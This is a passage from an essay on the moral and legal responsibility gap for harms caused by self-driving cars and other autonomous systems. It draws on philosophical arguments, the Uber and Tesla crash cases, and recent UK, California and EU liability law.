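If all three premises are true, nobody is to blame for some harms. Matthias supports the second premise by describing how programming has changed. A programmer can inspect and correct a line of code, but can discover what a neural network has learned only by testing how it behaves. Sparrow supports the third by arguing that punishment must make its target suffer in a way we would owe it compensation for if it were innocent, so docking a robot's wages or destroying it would not count as punishment. He compares autonomous weapons to child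 soldiers, who are too independent for a commander to control fully but not mature enough to bear the blame themselves.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, partly because he thinks respect for the enemy requires someone to be answerable for deaths in war. That requirement is harder to apply to roads, where people accept that some deaths are accidents.

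For cars, the second premise is the weakest. Matthias mainly had in mind machines that keep learning while in use, such as a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and then leaves someone waiting for half an hour. A self-driving car's network normally stays the same between software updates, so the company can test the exact version it releases. The company cannot foresee each crash, but it can estimate how many there will be. At Waymo's published rate, a fleet that drives 100 million miles will be involved in about 71 crashes that injure someone.

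Matthias replies that a statistic about how lifts perform does not help to decide who is responsible for a particular failure. But people do blame a drunk driver, even though he has no idea whom he will hit, because he knowingly took an unreasonable risk. A company that releases a car also knowingly takes a risk, so whether it deserves blame depends on whether that risk was reasonable.

### Can a machine be a moral agent?

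Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a machine can be a moral agent without deserving blame. On their account, an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil, even if it has no mind. People cannot sensibly punish such an agent, but they can correct, disconnect or delete it.

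Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. They are not morally neutral, because designers and users build purposes into them. But acting requires intentions, and a computer has none of its own. She worried that calling computers agents would hide the role of the people who design and use them.

The two sides would often recommend the same action. When Uber removed the braking delay from its software, Floridi and Sanders could have described this as correcting an agent, and Johnson as repairing a product. Under either view, no one can blame the car, so the responsibility gap remains.

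Johnson's worry does apply to Sparrow, who claims that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is false even for people. A manager who sends an untrained employee to do a dangerous job may share the blame for an accident, although the employee made his own decisions. Similarly, a car's maker could still be responsible for the harm the car does, even if the car were an agent.

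### Looking for a responsible person

Sven Nyholm used this point against the second premise in 2018. He accepted that a self-driving car has limited agency, but argued that it acts under human supervision, more like a subordinate than someone acting alone. People set its goals, monitor it and can change how it drives or take it off the road. The people who supervise it are therefore responsible. For a robotaxi, that is mainly the company, but with Tesla's driver-assistance software the driver also supervises the car from moment to moment.

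In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke similarly argues that responsibility for a weapon is spread through the military chain of command. If we look for one person who controlled everything, a shared failure can look like one for which nobody is responsible. At Uber, several people each controlled part of what went wrong. Some chose the braking delay, others decided to put only one operator in each car, and the operator looked away.

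In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens challenge the first premise by proposing that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Volvo made a similar promise in 2015, when it said it would accept full liability for its cars when they drove themselves. Such a promise can oblige someone to pay, explain or resign, but it is less clear that it can make them guilty. A mother who promises to take responsibility for her adult son's driving may owe his victims money, but she is not guilty of driving badly.

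Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin (2015) argued that all users of self-driving cars should share the cost of crashes, through a tax or compulsory insurance, without anyone having to find a culprit. They worried that making manufacturers pay for every crash would discourage them from developing a technology that could save lives. They also thought it unfair to blame one owner for a crash she could not have prevented, because everyone who uses a self-driving car takes the same kind of risk. If a million owners shared the cost of 50 crashes at £200,000 each, every owner would pay £10.

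This proposal accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents and deals only with their cost. Matthias had already mentioned taxes and insurance as ways to spread that cost. One practical weakness is that a manufacturer that never pays has less reason to prevent crashes, so insurers would need to recover the money from a company whose design was at fault.

Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a gap. He argues that responsibility is more flexible than the first premise assumes. Besides blaming people, we ask them to explain themselves, make amends and do better, and some of these practices can apply even where nobody foresaw the harm. Some can extend to machines, which people can at least correct. Tigard is right that a company can owe an explanation for a crash it could not have predicted. But Matthias and Sparrow were asking who deserves blame, and the company's explanation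 may show that nobody does.

### The nearest human

People may also be too quick to find someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had only limited control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the 2009 crash of an Air France plane after its autopilot disconnected and left the confused pilots to fly manually.

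The prosecution that followed the Tempe crash fits her description. In March 2019, a prosecutor from another county who reviewed the case found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was later charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Authorities said she had been watching a television programme on a phone. Her lawyers said the programme was only playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used for work.

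The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. The job was hard because people struggle to stay alert while watching a machine that rarely requires intervention. But Vasquez had agreed to do it and chose to look at a phone, so her conviction is not obviously unjust. It seems unfair, though, that nobody at Uber was criminally charged for designing a system that depended on her unbroken attention. People had foresight and control in this case, so there was no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense.

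A jury divided the blame differently in a case about Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

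Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the plaintiffs alleged two design faults: drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not meant to work, including on this road, and Autopilot did too little to keep them attentive. A driver who ignored its warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot, but he could reset it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the journey that ended in the crash, so it is hard to argue that Tesla could not have foreseen a distracted driver.

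In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending.

Tesla argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", according to Stempel's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that punitive damages should punish wrongdoing, and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But a company that was only a minor cause of a death could still have behaved badly, for example by ignoring a danger it knew about.

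Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. That limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million. The states argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation.

The result also depended on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most American states, a driver who was 67% responsible would have received no damages. Tesla could therefore have avoided the $243 million award if the same design had killed the driver instead of a bystander.

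### Meaningful human control

One way to avoid both gaps and scapegoats is to design systems so that a suitable person stays responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a precise meaning in 2018, with two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
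- **Tracing:** people can trace what the system does to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to be steering. This is another challenge to the second premise of the gap argument, because designers can control a car in this sense without predicting each move it makes. A car that reliably slows down when a child is near the road is doing what its designers had reason to want, even on a street they have never seen.

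Putting a human operator in Uber's car did not give anyone meaningful control over it. The car failed the tracking condition when it detected the coming collision and then delayed braking for a second. It probably failed the tracing condition too, because someone at Uber understood the delay well enough to choose it, but the company treated the operator as the person responsible for emergencies.

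Suryana and colleagues tried to turn tracking into a number. Their method, which they tested on the slow cyclist, scores a planned path T as

S(T) = B(w) · Σ wᵢSᵢ(T)

Here Sᵢ(T) measures, from 0 to 1, how well the path fits one person's reasons, such as the cyclist's, and wᵢ is that person's weight. The factor B(w) is 1 when everyone has equal weight and falls to 0 if anyone has none. It is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone completely. If the car's current path scores below 0.7, the software generates and scores alternatives.

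B(w) gives less protection than it seems to. For any set of weights, it multiplies every path's score by the same amount, so it cannot change which path comes first. If a designer gave the cyclist very little weight, B(w) would lower the scores without changing the choice of path. The researchers also wrote the formulas for everyone's reasons, so a high score does not prove that a real cyclist would agree. The method covers only tracking, so a path could score perfectly even if nobody had accepted responsibility for it.

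### How the law assigns the burden

Lawmakers can assign responsibility before anyone is hurt. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the "user-in-charge", a person in a position to take control of a self-driving car but not controlling it. While the self-driving feature is on, this person commits no offence if the car drives illegally. Each approved vehicle must have a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how it drives, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. Under a 2018 act, insurers compensate the victims. Companies can be fined or lose their authorisation, and giving false safety information that leads to death or serious injury can be a crime, according to Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation*. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring the whole act into force in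 the second half of 2027.

The immunity removes the most obvious moral crumple zone, but only in cars the government has authorised as self-driving. It would not have helped Vasquez, who was supervising a test car, or McGee, whose car had only driver assistance. Even in an authorised car, the immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. If that time were too short, the person in the seat could again take the blame for a situation the software had created.

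Under California traffic law, police could ticket only drivers, so officers in San Bruno could not ticket a driverless Waymo they saw make an illegal U-turn. Since 1 July 2026, officers who see an apparent violation have been able to send the manufacturer a notice, under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). Wheelfront reports that a notice carries no fine, but the company must give the state details within 72 hours, or 24 hours in serious cases. The DMV investigates and can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit, according to The Washington Times (2026). A suspension would stop Waymo's driverless rides in the state, which would matter far more to the company than a fine of a few hundred dollars.

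The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a product has to prove that it was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Proving this can still be difficult when the evidence is inside a neural network, so courts can order the company to disclose it. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when one is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

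These powers address a problem that arose in the Benavides case, where the judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

Under the directive, manufacturers also cannot use the excuse that Matthias gave his programmer. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A company may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence.

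### Does paying for the harm close the gap?

These rules can close most of the financial gap for people injured by a car, because an insurer or a company pays whether or not anyone deserves blame. The moral gap is smaller than Matthias suggested, because in most of the known cases somebody could have foreseen the danger. But payment alone does not establish who that was. In June 2026, DaSilva's *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD* reported that Tesla had settled a lawsuit over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving. A settlement like this may suit the family, but it usually ends a case before a court decides whether the company did anything wrong.

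Liability without blame can also lead a company to treat the harm it does as a business expense. Suppose a fault in a car's software will seriously injure ten people, each injury costs the company $2 million in compensation, and fixing the fault costs $30 million. A company that cares only about money will leave the fault alone and pay the $20 million. Most people would say that the company deserves condemnation as well as having to pay compensation. Punitive damages express this condemnation and make it more expensive to leave the fault alone, which is a good reason to keep them, even if some awards are too large.

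Some harms would remain for which nobody deserves blame. A company might test its cars thoroughly, disclose their risks and fix known faults quickly, and one of its cars might still hurt someone in a way nobody could reasonably have expected. The victim should get compensation and an explanation, but blaming an engineer would be unjust. People already accept that nobody is to blame when a healthy driver has a sudden heart attack and hits somebody. The lack of blame becomes a concern only if companies can leave such cases unexplained, because then nobody can tell bad luck from carelessness.

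The law still doesn't guarantee even financial compensation to people harmed by scoring models. The EU directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. If a welfare model wrongly flags a woman and she loses her benefits, she has no claim under it unless the decision also damages her health. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, including discrimination, but withdrew it in 2025.

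The victims of Robodebt's false debts got money back through a court settlement, but the settlement did not establish which officials were to blame. The Royal Commission investigated this and referred some individuals for possible civil or criminal proceedings. It listed them in a sealed chapter, so the victims could not see the names when the report came out.
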